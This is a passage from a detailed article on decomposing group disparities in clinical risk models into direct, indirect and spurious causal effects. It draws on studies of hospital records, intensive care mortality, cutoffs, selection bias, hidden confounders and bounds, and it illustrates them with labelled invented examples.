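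| Invented example | Share of group A | Share of group B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, private insurance | 32% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Older, Medicaid or uninsured | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Younger, private insurance | 48% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Younger, Medicaid or uninsured | 12% | 40% | 0.3 |

These weights are mild, but they still reduce precision. By a standard formula for *effective sample size*, 1,000 weighted patients in group B give about as much precision as 590 unweighted ones. If only 1% of group B were older and privately insured, each of them would count 32 times, and a few patients could determine the result. If group B had no such patients, weighting would be impossible. An outcome model would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other patients.

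To check overlap, the analyst can predict each patient's group from the other variables, plot the predicted probabilities for each group, and look at the largest weights. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are a sign of poor overlap. Dropping patients who have no counterpart in the other group restores overlap, but the result then describes only the patients who remain.

Detailed records make poor overlap more likely, because hundreds of variables together may identify a patient's group almost perfectly. Pfohl and colleagues show that in that case, the best model without a group label behaves like the best model with one, regardless of how the data were produced. If the label adds nothing to a model, the reason may therefore be only that the other variables already reveal the group.

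### Comparing the outcome with the score

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, the best possible score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome itself. This score is each patient's true risk given the group and all the other variables. If a model's effects differ from those in the records, either the model departs from that score or the estimates are wrong.

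The refitted model from the flip-test example, which has no group label, shows how the comparison works (again assuming that the original formula gives patients' true risks):

| Invented example (points) | Readmissions | Refitted score | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Indirect | 3.3 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Spurious | −3.2 | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| Gap | 2.1 | 0.4 | −1.7 |

The refitted model therefore inherits nearly all of its effect through insurance.

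### Four diseases in two databases

Kashyap and colleagues built this comparison into a five-step procedure:

1. Define the prediction task, the protected attribute and the other variables.
2. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the records.
3. Train a baseline model and estimate the same effects in its output.
4. Choose which effects to reduce, using what is already known about disparities in the disease.
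5. Apply remedies and measure both the effects and the loss of accuracy.

The researchers tested it on four diseases. The data for heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes came from records of about 5.3 million patients at a New York medical center, and the data for schizophrenia came from Medicaid records of 25 million people in 11 states. For each disease, the model predicted which at-risk patients would develop it. For schizophrenia, for example, the at-risk patients were people with a psychosis diagnosis. The researchers compared men with women for heart attack and lupus, and Black with White patients for diabetes and schizophrenia.

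For the three hospital tasks, a *foundation model* reduced each patient's history to 768 numbers. This general-purpose model had been trained to predict the next event in a patient's record. A logistic regression then predicted the disease from the 768 numbers, demographics and how often the patient used care. The schizophrenia model used 1,570 features. All these numbers and features count as mediators, which makes estimation hard.

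Kashyap and colleagues tested doubly robust estimates on simulated patients. With 750 mediators and 10,000 patients, the average error was 79% of the true value for the direct effect and 124% for the indirect effect. With 100,000 patients, the errors were still 32% and 53%. They say estimation becomes difficult with 500 or more mediators, although the simulations they report start at 750.

Their solution was to keep only the mediators that best predicted the outcome. In the simulation with 750 mediators and 100,000 patients, keeping the top fifth cut the errors to 11% and 18%. But with 1,250 mediators, the same step raised the error in the indirect effect from 30% to 93%. Nobody knows the true effects in real records, so an analyst can't easily tell whether dropping mediators has helped.

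With that caution, these are their estimates in percentage points:

| Disease and comparison | Direct: records | Direct: model | Indirect: records | Indirect: model | Spurious: records | Spurious: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, men and women | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus, men and women | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes, Black and White | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
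| Schizophrenia, Black and White | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −6.9 |

A positive direct effect means a higher chance of the diagnosis for men in the first two rows and for Black patients in the last two. Clinicians are known to overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, and the direct effect of race on that diagnosis rises from 0.018 in the records (95% interval 0.005 to 0.031) to 0.120 in the model (0.104 to 0.134). Kashyap and colleagues call this a tenfold increase, though it is closer to sevenfold, and conclude that the model relies on race more than a clinician might.

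### How a cutoff can enlarge a gap

That conclusion compares two kinds of quantity. Before estimating the model's effects, Kashyap and colleagues converted its scores into yes-or-no predictions, using the cutoff with the best combination of sensitivity (the share of future cases flagged) and specificity (the share of other patients not flagged).

Plečko and Bareinboim use a hiring example to show how much a cutoff can widen a disparity. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and a model given only the applicant's sex correctly scores women at 0.49 and men at 0.51. If the company then hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires every man and no woman, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. They call the difference between the yes-or-no output and the score the *margin complement*, and show how to divide the effect along each path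 into a part from the score and a part from the cutoff.

A cutoff can also hide a direct effect. In the invented example, the formula adds 2 points for group B, but the consequences depend on how many patients those points move across the line:

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16.6% | 18.7% | 2.0 | 3.3 | −3.2 | 2.1 |
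| Flagged above 30% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 0 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Flagged above 36% | 17.2% | 24.0% | 4.8 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 6.8 |
| Flagged above 6% | 56.8% | 100% | 43.2 | 0 | 0 | 43.2 |

At a threshold of 30%, the group label changes no patient's classification. At a threshold of 6%, it determines the classification of every younger, privately insured patient who is not severely ill, because these patients score 5% in group A and 7% in group B.

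Cutoffs that balance sensitivity and specificity usually flag many more people than will develop an uncommon disease. When more people are flagged, the gaps in percentage points can be larger, even if the scores match the true risks. The rise from 1.8 to 12.0 points for schizophrenia therefore reflects both the model's scores and the cutoff. Estimating the effects on the predicted probabilities would separate the two, but Kashyap and colleagues report effects only for the yes-or-no output.

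If a hospital acts on the flags, the enlarged gap still matters to patients. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that someone who accepts a path as legitimate must still decide whether a cutoff may widen the difference along it. Under *weak business necessity*, the output may reproduce the difference in the outcome but not enlarge it, while under *strong business necessity* it may do both. In their example from a Boston intensive care unit, a model selects the riskier half of patients for the closest monitoring. The direct effect lowered Black patients' chance of selection, and the cutoff enlarged that effect.

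### A direct effect of gender without a gender input

Kashyap and colleagues also trained models without race or gender. The direct effect of gender must be zero in such a model, as in a flip test, but they report direct effects of 5.8 points for heart attack and −8.9 points for lupus.

The most likely explanation is the step that dropped mediators. The heart attack model uses all 768 numbers from the patient's history, but the estimator holds only the selected ones fixed. Men and women also differ in the numbers left out, and any influence of those differences on the output is counted as part of the direct effect. Ordinary estimation error may also contribute.

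The same problem affects the models that did include gender. For heart attack, the direct effect was 7.3 points with gender as an input and 5.8 without it, so most of the 7.3 points probably don't come from the gender field. For schizophrenia, by contrast, removing demographics cut the direct effect from 12.0 points to 1.4, with an interval that includes zero. This is good evidence that the schizophrenia model did use race, even if the cutoff exaggerates how much. A flip test on the original model would have measured its use of race without any estimator.

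The signs of the indirect effects are inconsistent in the paper's second version. The appendix defines the total effect as the direct effect minus the indirect effect, but in the tables the total is the sum of the two (7.3 + 15.3 = 22.6 for heart attack). In the text, the positive indirect effect for heart attack is described as higher risk for patients with histories typical of men, which fits the tables. The positive effects for diabetes and schizophrenia are described as higher risk for patients with histories typical of White patients, which fits the appendix. These interpretations can't both be right under one sign convention, so the direction of the indirect effects is uncertain.

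Some figures also differ between the text and the tables. The upper limit for the direct effect in the diabetes model is 5.0 points in the table and 13.4 in the text. For one of the lupus remedies, the text gives the direct effect as −3.0 points, but the table lists −3.0 as the total effect and −2.2 as the direct effect.

### Comparing remedies

Besides removing demographics, Kashyap and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effects. They deleted the features that differ most between the groups. They also tried greedy selection, which weighs each feature's predictive value against that difference. A *path penalty* raises the training loss for any effect along chosen paths. The software estimates this effect by changing the recorded group. *Causally fair resampling* finds a distribution of group and mediators in which the targeted effect is close to zero, and averages the predictions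 over it.

| Remedy | Heart attack: discrimination | Heart attack: direct | Heart attack: indirect | Schizophrenia: discrimination | Schizophrenia: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 7.3 | 15.3 | 0.76 | 12.0 |
| Remove race and gender | 0.81 | 5.8 | 14.9 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| Greedy selection | 0.76 | −0.5 | 7.4 | 0.76 | −0.4 |
| Delete features that differ most | 0.70 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
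| Penalty on all paths | 0.66 | −3.2 | 2.9 | 0.74 | −0.3 |
| Resampling | 0.81 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 0.73 | 0.8 |

No remedy was best for every disease. For heart attack, resampling nearly eliminated the direct effect with almost no loss of predictive discrimination, but every remedy that halved the indirect effect made the model clearly worse. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, describes the same pattern. Removing direct effects often reduces accuracy only slightly, while restricting indirect effects reduces it more because the mediators carry predictive information, much of which is about illness in a medical model.

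Blocking one path can also increase the effect through another. In the schizophrenia model, penalizing only the indirect effect raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 17.7 points. A constraint that pushes error rates toward equality without considering paths reduced discrimination to below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing, for three of the four diseases.

Given the doubts about the estimates, small differences between remedies should not determine which one to use. The large difference for schizophrenia is more informative, because simply removing race and gender cut the direct effect by almost 90% and left the model's discrimination nearly unchanged.

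### Removing race from a model

However, discrimination measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, and removing race can make predictions less accurate in other ways. In the invented example, the model refitted without the group label underestimates group B's average risk by about 0.9 points and overestimates group A's by the same amount.

According to Pfohl and colleagues, a group label improves the best available predictions if and only if the outcome still depends on group among patients with the same inputs. In census data, adding race improved predictions of who had public insurance for nearly every racial group, but improved predictions of income only slightly.

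Studies of colorectal cancer are consistent with the invented example. Khor and colleagues (2023) studied predictions of whether the cancer would return after treatment. According to ConsultantLive, they found that removing race and ethnicity from the inputs worsened several measures of fairness and could lead to inappropriate care for minority patients. Fitting a separate model for each group, or letting race interact with other inputs, did not improve fairness.

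MDedge describes a screening study led by Anna Zink, in which Black participants made up 74.4% of the predicted high-risk group when the model used race and 66.1% when it did not. The model's discrimination among Black participants barely changed (0.611 with race, 0.608 without). This is expected, because adding the same number of points to everyone in a group does not change their ranking within it. An analyst who checks only discrimination within each group could easily miss the harm.

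The practical loss from omitting race can also be small. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues fitted two diabetes models to about 18,000 people in a national health survey, using age and body mass index with or without race and ethnicity. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. At the recommended cutoff for a blood test, a risk of 1.5%, the two models still led to the same recommendation for 94% of people. Most of the others were close to the cutoff, where testing has little net benefit or harm. In a simplified cost-benefit calculation, using race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

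The same article describes a better solution for kidney function. Older equations added an adjustment for Black patients, and many hospitals dropped it by applying the calculation for White patients to everyone. This tended to underestimate Black patients' kidney function, which risked unnecessary treatment. A later equation replaced race with cystatin C, a substance in the blood, and its estimates are approximately calibrated. If a hospital can measure what race stands in for, it doesn't have to choose between using race and accepting worse predictions.

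Removing race from a model's inputs can also make the model less fair by causal measures. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a free Python library that computes direct, indirect and spurious effects. In an example with law school grades, a model that included race passed a test of counterfactual fairness. When Mahajan removed race from the inputs, changing a Black student's race to White in the causal model raised the predicted grade by 0.50.

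Mahajan's library averages the direct effect over both directions of change, from A to B and from B to A. In the version of the invented example with an interaction, the direct effect is 4.0 or 7.0 points depending on the direction, so the average is 5.5. This is a reasonable compromise, but it hides the interaction, so analysts who use the library need to know about the averaging.

### Splitting a gap in accuracy

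The effects so far concern average outcomes and outputs, but the same approach can explain why a model makes more errors in one group. The basic method divides the gap in two. *Patient mix* is the part that arises because the groups have different inputs. The rest arises because patients with the same inputs have different outcomes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the split like this, in slightly different notation:

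Gap in error = [error with B's mix and A's risks − error in A] + [error in B − error with B's mix and A's risks]

Feng and colleagues go further and divide the patient mix into baseline variables, such as demographics, and the remaining inputs. If the analyst uses the confounders as the baseline and the mediators as the rest, the three parts correspond to the spurious, indirect and direct effects. In the invented example with a 30% cutoff and correct risks, the share of misclassified patients changes as follows:

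| Invented example | Misclassified | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 19.72% | |
| With group B's ages | 16.76% | −2.96 |
| Also with group B's insurance and illness | 20.60% | +3.84 |
| Also with group B's risks, 2 points higher (group B itself) | 21.64% | +1.04 |

The two-part method would attribute 0.88 points to patient mix and 1.04 to changed risks. The first figure is small because age and insurance have large effects in opposite directions, which offset each other.

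Feng and colleagues applied their decomposition method to a readmission model that a safety-net hospital had trained on its general patients. Accuracy fell from 70% among those patients to 53% among patients with heart failure. Nearly every input differed between the two populations, so listing the differences did not help explain the fall. The method attributed most of it to patient mix, mainly to two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

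Feng and colleagues trained a model of public insurance coverage in Nebraska and tested it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because people with the same inputs had different coverage in the two states. Income contributed most to that difference. Refitting a model to a sample that resembles the new population can help when accuracy falls because the mix of patients differs. When patients with the same inputs have different outcomes, refitting usually requires new data from that population.

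Accuracy can also fall much more for a few patients than it does on average. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore searches for subgroups with a large fall in accuracy, after an expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum fall worth finding.

Pfohl and colleagues make a similar comparison by weighting the whole population so that its inputs match those of one group. They then compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group. If the two agree, patient mix can explain the gap. But a badly fitted model can also pass this check. A model without a group label may perform poorly for patients with certain inputs because the training data included few of them. If those inputs are more common in group B, the resulting errors will appear to come from patient mix, although a better model would have avoided them.

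Error rates that condition on the outcome, such as the false positive rate, are harder to split into causal paths. Mahajan's library can split them only for models without mediators, because the effects are otherwise not identifiable. In an example with census data, the model without mediators gave everyone the same prediction, so there was nothing to analyze. Removing the mediators from most clinical models would remove the information about the patient's illness.

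## Patient selection and unmeasured causes

All the decompositions so far assume that the records contain a representative sample of each group and every variable that matters. But a hospital has records only for people who became its patients, and no record covers everything that affects their health. Either problem can create an apparent direct effect of group membership or hide a real one.

### A survival advantage for minority patients

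Plečko and colleagues faced both problems in their study of intensive care. They analyzed 1,035,890 admissions to 181 Australian hospitals between 2018 and 2024, 3.7% of them for Indigenous patients. They also analyzed 38,844 admissions of Black and White patients to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, 11.9% of them for Black patients.

Their graph is the standard fairness model. Age and sex are confounders, and so is socioeconomic status in Australia, where the researchers inferred it from postcodes. The Boston data did not include it. The mediators are chronic health, diagnosis, severity of illness, and whether the admission was elective. The outcome is death in hospital. The researchers subtract the minority's death rate from the majority's, so a positive number means that majority patients died more often (the invented example subtracts in the other direction):

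| Part of the gap in deaths (percentage points) | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.8 |

In Australia, Indigenous patients died more often than other patients (7.9% versus 7.5%), while in Boston, Black patients died less often than White patients (6.9% versus 7.7%). Although the total gaps have opposite signs, each part of the gap has the same sign in both countries.

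The spurious effect is positive because minority patients were on average 13.6 years younger in Australia and 6.3 years younger in Boston. The indirect effect is negative because minority patients had worse chronic health and more often arrived for reasons that carry a higher risk of death. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients and 45% of others came for medical treatment instead of surgery, compared with 75% of Black patients and 60% of White patients in Boston. Indigenous patients were also more severely ill than other patients of the same age, but there was no clear difference in severity between Black and White patients in Boston.

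Surprisingly, the direct effect favored patients from the minority group, who were more likely to survive than other patients with the same recorded age, health, diagnosis and severity.

Race can also affect how old people are when they first need intensive care, even though it does not affect their date of birth. Plečko and colleagues attribute the younger ages to chronic disease and poor access to primary care. If they are right, age at admission is partly a consequence of group membership, and some of the spurious effect (1.8 points in Australia and 1.1 in Boston) is not spurious.

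### How admission selects patients

To find the source of the direct effect, the researchers estimated it separately for four age groups and three types of admission: medical, emergency surgery and elective surgery. The survival advantage appeared among medical admissions in both countries. The researchers doubt that biology explains it, because a biological advantage would probably also help surgical patients, and because Indigenous Australians and African Americans have very different ancestry.

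The researchers suggest instead that minority patients more often enter intensive care with conditions that primary care would have treated earlier in majority patients, so the majority patients who reach intensive care would be the more serious cases. The Australian data cover 98% of the country's intensive care units, which allowed the researchers to compare admissions with census figures. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter for elective surgery.

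Admission is a collider here, because severity of illness and access to primary care both affect it. The invented example can illustrate this with 1,000 younger, privately insured people in each group who have the same serious illness, leaving aside the 2 points for the group label. In each group, 200 have a dangerous form of the illness, with a 50% chance of readmission after a hospital stay, and 800 have a milder form, with a 20% chance. The records list everyone as severely ill but don't distinguish between the two forms. The hospital admits everyone with the dangerous form. Primary care keeps 600 of the milder cases out of hospital in group A but only 400 in group B.

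| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients with the dangerous form | 200 | 200 |
| Inpatients with the milder form | 200 | 400 |
| Share of inpatients with the dangerous form | 50% | 33% |
| Readmissions | 140 | 180 |
| Readmission rate among inpatients | 35% | 30% |

An analyst with these records would find a direct effect of −5 points for group B. The effect arises only because milder cases make up a larger share of group B's inpatients. People with the same form of the illness have the same risk in both groups, so neither biology nor hospital treatment produces the effect. A prediction model fitted to the inpatients would subtract 5 points for group B. Its scores would be accurate for inpatients, but a hospital that used them to allocate follow-up would favor group A, even though group B has more readmissions per 1,000 people with the illness.

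Selection alone could produce the direct effect in the intensive care study, so the effect is not evidence of protective biology or of better treatment for minority patients.

### Evidence for and against the explanation

Plečko and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing patterns across the 12 combinations of age and admission type. In Australia, the survival advantage tended to be larger in combinations where Indigenous people had a higher relative risk of admission (correlation 0.45, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.68). Among patients who survived, those from the minority group were also more likely to return to intensive care. This difference in readmission tended to be larger where the survival advantage was larger (correlation 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in Boston). Poor access to primary care could explain all three patterns.

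This explanation is still a hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained. Admissions would also rise if a disease were more common in the minority group, even if the cases were no milder. The study has no data on patients' use of primary care or on the people whom primary care kept out of hospital. Recorded severity was not lower among minority patients, so the explanation works only if their illness was milder in ways that the severity scores missed. The study also did not compare treatment within intensive care, so it cannot rule out differences there.

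The researchers also mapped how much more likely Indigenous people were than others to enter intensive care in each part of Australia, because a large gap could be a sign of poor primary care. In one remote area, they were up to ten times as likely. Health officials can use the map to decide where to look, but high rates of disease could produce the same pattern.

An earlier analysis of the same Australian database, by a team that included two of this study's researchers, points in the opposite direction. Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care*, studied 330,712 admissions from 2017 to 2019. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity and socioeconomic status, Indigenous patients had 1.11 times the odds of dying in hospital compared with other patients (95% interval 1.01 to 1.22).

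This analysis included only each patient's first admission and left out 35% of admissions, many for lack of data. Its main survival model also adjusted for hospital type, state and remoteness, which Plečko and colleagues did not include. Any of these differences could reverse a direct effect as small as half a point. Until someone reconciles the two results, the sign of the direct effect in Australia is uncertain.

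### Following patients for 180 days

Counting only deaths in hospital leaves out patients who die soon after going home. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) therefore extends the decomposition to time until death, using 249,958 Australian admissions from January 2023 to July 2024. For each day after admission, the method estimates each patient's chance of still being alive, then splits the difference between the groups' average chances into the same three effects.

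Some patients are still alive when their records end. These records are *censored*, meaning the analyst knows only that the patient survived at least that long. Censoring does little harm if it depends only on the date when someone extracted the data, because that date is unrelated to the patient's health.

The survival gap favoring non-Indigenous patients grew for the first three weeks, then shrank, and after day 80 it was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the effects behind it persisted. By day 50, the indirect effect had lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points, and it continued to grow until day 180. The spurious effect, probably due to younger age, increasingly offset the indirect effect. The direct effect favored Indigenous patients, growing until about day 50 and then remaining steady.

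Follow-up after discharge makes it less likely that the advantage reflected where patients died instead of how many died. It does not test for selection, because patients with milder illness would also survive longer after discharge. The longer-term finding also conflicts with the 12-month results of Secombe and colleagues, who found a 20% higher adjusted risk of death for Indigenous patients.

Readmission is harder to analyze than death because patients who die can no longer return. Follow-up also ends when the data are extracted, but that date is unrelated to health, whereas the frailest patients are more likely both to die and to need readmission. Plečko therefore estimates readmissions in a hypothetical world where death does not prevent them. This requires an assumption about how closely the times of death and readmission are related, which cannot be determined from the data, so the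 analysis uses three values of Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation (0.1, 0.5 and 0.8). The direct effect suggests more readmissions for Indigenous patients, but the intervals are too wide for a firm conclusion.

### Why the direct effect includes every unlisted mediator

The direct effect includes every path that does not go through the listed mediators. If the records omit a mediator, its influence usually becomes part of the direct effect. This is probably why the heart attack model showed a direct effect of gender even though it did not use gender.

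The invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the original formula gives patients' true risks of readmission, and the analyst decomposes the gap in readmissions with different mediators on record:

| Mediators on record (invented example) | Direct effect (points) | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance and severe illness | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Insurance only | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Severe illness only | about 3.4 | about 1.9 |
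| Neither | 5.3 | 0 |

Leaving out severe illness changes nothing, because in this example group membership affects illness only through insurance. Leaving out insurance adds about 1.4 points to the direct effect, about the same amount that deleting it from the model added to the group label. The total stays at 5.3 in every row.

Income, unrecorded severity and trust in care could all contribute to direct effects in hospital data. Plečko and colleagues argue that missing data on income and other social conditions would not explain the survival advantage of minority patients. Poverty raises the risk of death, and minority patients are poorer on average, so comparing patients with equal incomes should make the advantage larger. But this assumes that poverty raises the risk of death among patients who have reached intensive care. By the researchers' own explanation, poverty may lower that risk,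 because people with little access to primary care would tend to arrive with milder illness.

Patients' trust in hospitals can contribute to both direct and indirect effects. A patient who distrusts hospitals may arrive late and therefore be sicker, which severity scores at least partly capture. The same patient may skip follow-up appointments, and any resulting harm counts toward the direct effect unless the records include those appointments. Secombe and colleagues list other factors missing from their data, including patients' ability to function before admission, living arrangements and family support.

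### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No analysis can adjust for a cause that nobody recorded, but it is possible to calculate how strong the cause would have to be to explain a result. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. The simplest version uses one formula:

Bias = effect of the hidden cause on the outcome × difference in how common it is between the groups

The second term compares patients who are alike on all recorded variables. The formula assumes that the hidden cause has the same effect in both groups and that the difference between the groups is the same for every kind of patient.

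Take the direct effect of 2.0 points on readmissions in the invented example, and suppose the hidden cause is having nobody at home to help. The analyst does not know how much this raises the risk of readmission, so the next step is to try several values and divide 2.0 by each one:

| Effect of having no help at home (invented example) | How much more common it must be in group B to erase the direct effect |
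|---|---|
| 5 points | 40 percentage points |
| 10 points | 20 percentage points |
| 20 points | 10 percentage points |
| 30 points | 7 percentage points |

The analyst then judges whether any of these combinations is plausible, usually by comparing them with recorded variables. Being older adds 10 points to the risk directly, and the groups' shares of older patients differ by 20 percentage points. A hidden cause with the same effect and the same difference between groups, but more common in group B, would therefore explain the whole direct effect of 2 points. Being on Medicaid or uninsured adds 5 points directly, and the groups differ by 30 percentage points. A hidden cause like insurance would explain 1.5 points and leave 0.5 unexplained.

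The last step is to repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval closest to zero. If the interval ran from 0.8 to 3.2 points, a hidden cause that explained only 0.8 points would be enough to make the data compatible with a true effect of zero.

The same calculation shows that the Australian result is fragile. In Secombe and colleagues' data, 52% of Indigenous patients and 14% of other patients lived in outer regional or remote areas, a difference of 38 percentage points. If living there lowered the risk of death in hospital by 1.3 percentage points among otherwise similar patients, it would account for the whole direct effect of 0.5 points. That could happen if, for example, small regional units admitted less serious cases. The difference in remoteness is probably smaller among patients with similar postcodes and diagnoses, so the required effect would be larger. Plečko (2026)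 names remoteness as a possible hidden cause and leaves a sensitivity analysis to future work.

The effect through a mediator needs its own test, because a hidden cause may affect both the mediator and the outcome. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) gives formulas for this case, based on earlier work by VanderWeele. In the invented example, the 3.3 points through insurance come from an 11-point effect of coverage. To explain all 11 points, a hidden cause such as poverty that raised the risk of readmission by 20 points would have to be 55 percentage points more common among people who are uninsured or on Medicaid than among privately insured people of the same group and age. The effect through insurance is therefore much harder to explain away than the direct effect.

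Park and Kang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, measure the strength of a hidden cause by R², the share of variation it would explain. This gives researchers a standard way to report how robust a finding is, whatever units the variables have.

### Bounds instead of single estimates

An analyst who can set a limit on the strength of hidden causes can also report *bounds*, the lowest and highest values of an effect that are compatible with the data and that limit. In the invented example, if no hidden cause is stronger than insurance in either direction, the direct effect is between 0.5 and 3.5 points. If a hidden cause could be as strong as age, the bounds widen to 0 and 4.0 points.

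Some bounds require no limit on the hidden causes. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) ask what share of the patients who would die without a treatment receive it. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 treatments went to patients who would have survived without them, so between 40 and 50 went to the 90 who needed them. The treatment rate among those 90 is therefore between 44% and 56%, no matter how the doctors chose whom to treat.

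If only 30 of the 100 would die and doctors treat 30, the same reasoning allows any rate from 0% to 100%. Recorded variables can narrow this range. Suppose 30 of the patients are elderly, 27 of them would die untreated, and doctors treat 27 of them. Among the 70 younger patients, 3 would die untreated and doctors treat 3. Only 3 elderly patients would survive untreated, so at least 24 of the 27 treatments given to elderly patients went to those who needed them, and the overall rate is between 80% and 100%.

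Byun and colleagues use data from before a treatment existed to estimate who would die without it. They applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, and assumed a limit on the strength of unmeasured causes to get tighter bounds. They found a racial inequity in who received the drug, and unmeasured causes as strong as important recorded ones could not explain it. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary adjusted comparison, but it assumes that untreated risk stays the same over time for similar patients. This assumption is demanding for COVID-19 because new variants and vaccination changed the risk of death.

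Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The parameter Γ (gamma) limits how strong hidden causes can be, and Γ = 1 means there are none. If the two groups are equal in size, Γ = 2 means that learning the hidden cause could change the probability that a patient belongs to group B from one half to anything between one third and two thirds. The bounds widen as Γ increases.

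In simulated data with known effects, the bounds contained the true effects when Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden causes were wrong. Models were also trained to keep the worst case within the bounds close to zero. In one simulation, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model, between 0.05 and 0.06 for a model trained for fairness without regard to hidden causes, and between 0.00 and 0.01 for the model trained using the bounds. The improvement over the second model is uncertain because that model's results varied by about 0.05 between runs.

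In a test on real prison sentences for drug offenses, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders than for White offenders, while the new model predicted similar lengths for both groups. The training changed the predictions, but the test can't show whether it made them fair because nobody knows the true effects in these data.

If the causal graph is also in doubt, the bounds have to cover several graphs. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* learns a set of graphs that fit the data, discards those that contradict expert knowledge, and samples many causal models from each remaining graph. It applies this method to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and finds a spurious effect that raised the scores of African American defendants and a direct effect of age that lowered the scores of older defendants. The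 intervals depend partly on the starting assumptions of the sampling, since the data alone cannot determine these effects.

Bounds can also allow for people missing from the data. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, add selection to the causal graph as a variable and vary the share of people missing. In the invented example, a cutoff of 30% flags 22% of group A and 24% of group B. If 5% of each group were missing from the records, the true share flagged could be from 20.9% to 25.9% in group A and from 22.8% to 27.8% in group B. The gap, which is 2.0 points in the recorded data, could then be anywhere from −3.1 to 6.9 points.

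Fawkes and colleagues applied their method to models trained on 14 standard datasets. Gaps in the share of people flagged were the most robust measure because they do not depend on recorded outcomes. Gaps in error rates were more fragile. For one model, which was trained on census data to have equal error rates, the worst-case gap reached its maximum possible value once 5% of people were missing and 5% of outcomes were recorded wrongly. The worst case is rarely the true one, but a hospital still cannot treat equal error rates among its own patients as proof of equal error rates among everyone it serves.

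### Using recorded variables in place of a hidden cause

Records sometimes contain variables related to a hidden cause. *Proximal* methods use two of these variables to correct for it. Researchers also call these variables proxies, but they stand in for the hidden cause rather than the protected attribute.

Zhang, Shan and Li (2026) develop this approach in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* for hidden causes that group membership affects. They apply it to racial differences in life satisfaction, with perceived discrimination as the mediator and socioeconomic status as the imperfectly measured cause. The approach uses two stand-ins for the hidden cause. One may affect the mediator, but must be related to the outcome only through the hidden cause once the analyst accounts for the recorded variables. The other may affect the outcome, but must be related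 to the mediator only through the hidden cause. Both must also be detailed enough to reflect differences in the hidden cause, so a yes-or-no answer cannot stand in for five levels of poverty.

In a study of insurance and readmission, poverty could be the hidden cause. Whether a patient's employer offers a health plan might serve as the first stand-in for poverty, and difficulty paying for food as the second. The second would fail if uninsured patients could not afford food because of their medical bills, since insurance would then directly affect their ability to pay for food. The analyst has to use outside knowledge to rule this out.

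*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) extends the approach to effects along a single path when there is a recanting witness. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) offers a simpler procedure that combines routine measurements, such as vital signs, into a few summary variables and adds them to an ordinary regression. This could help account for severity of illness, which affects many routine measurements. It is less promising for trust in care, because hospitals rarely record anything that reflects trust.

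## Errors in outcomes, instruments and race records

Even after an analyst has dealt with missing patients and hidden causes, the recorded values may be wrong more often in one group than in another. A correct graph of the recorded data can then lead to a misleading answer. To address this, the analyst can draw each doubtful variable as two nodes, with an arrow from the true value to the recorded value. Other arrows show what else affects the recorded value.

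In the invented example, suppose that the original formula gives patients' true risks, but some patients are readmitted to a different hospital that does not share its records. The analyst's data therefore contain only 90% of group A's readmissions and 80% of group B's. The graph now needs an arrow from group to recorded readmission that bypasses true readmission.

| Invented example (points) | True readmissions | Recorded readmissions |
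|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.00 | −0.06 |
| Indirect | 3.30 | 2.64 |
| Spurious | −3.20 | −2.56 |
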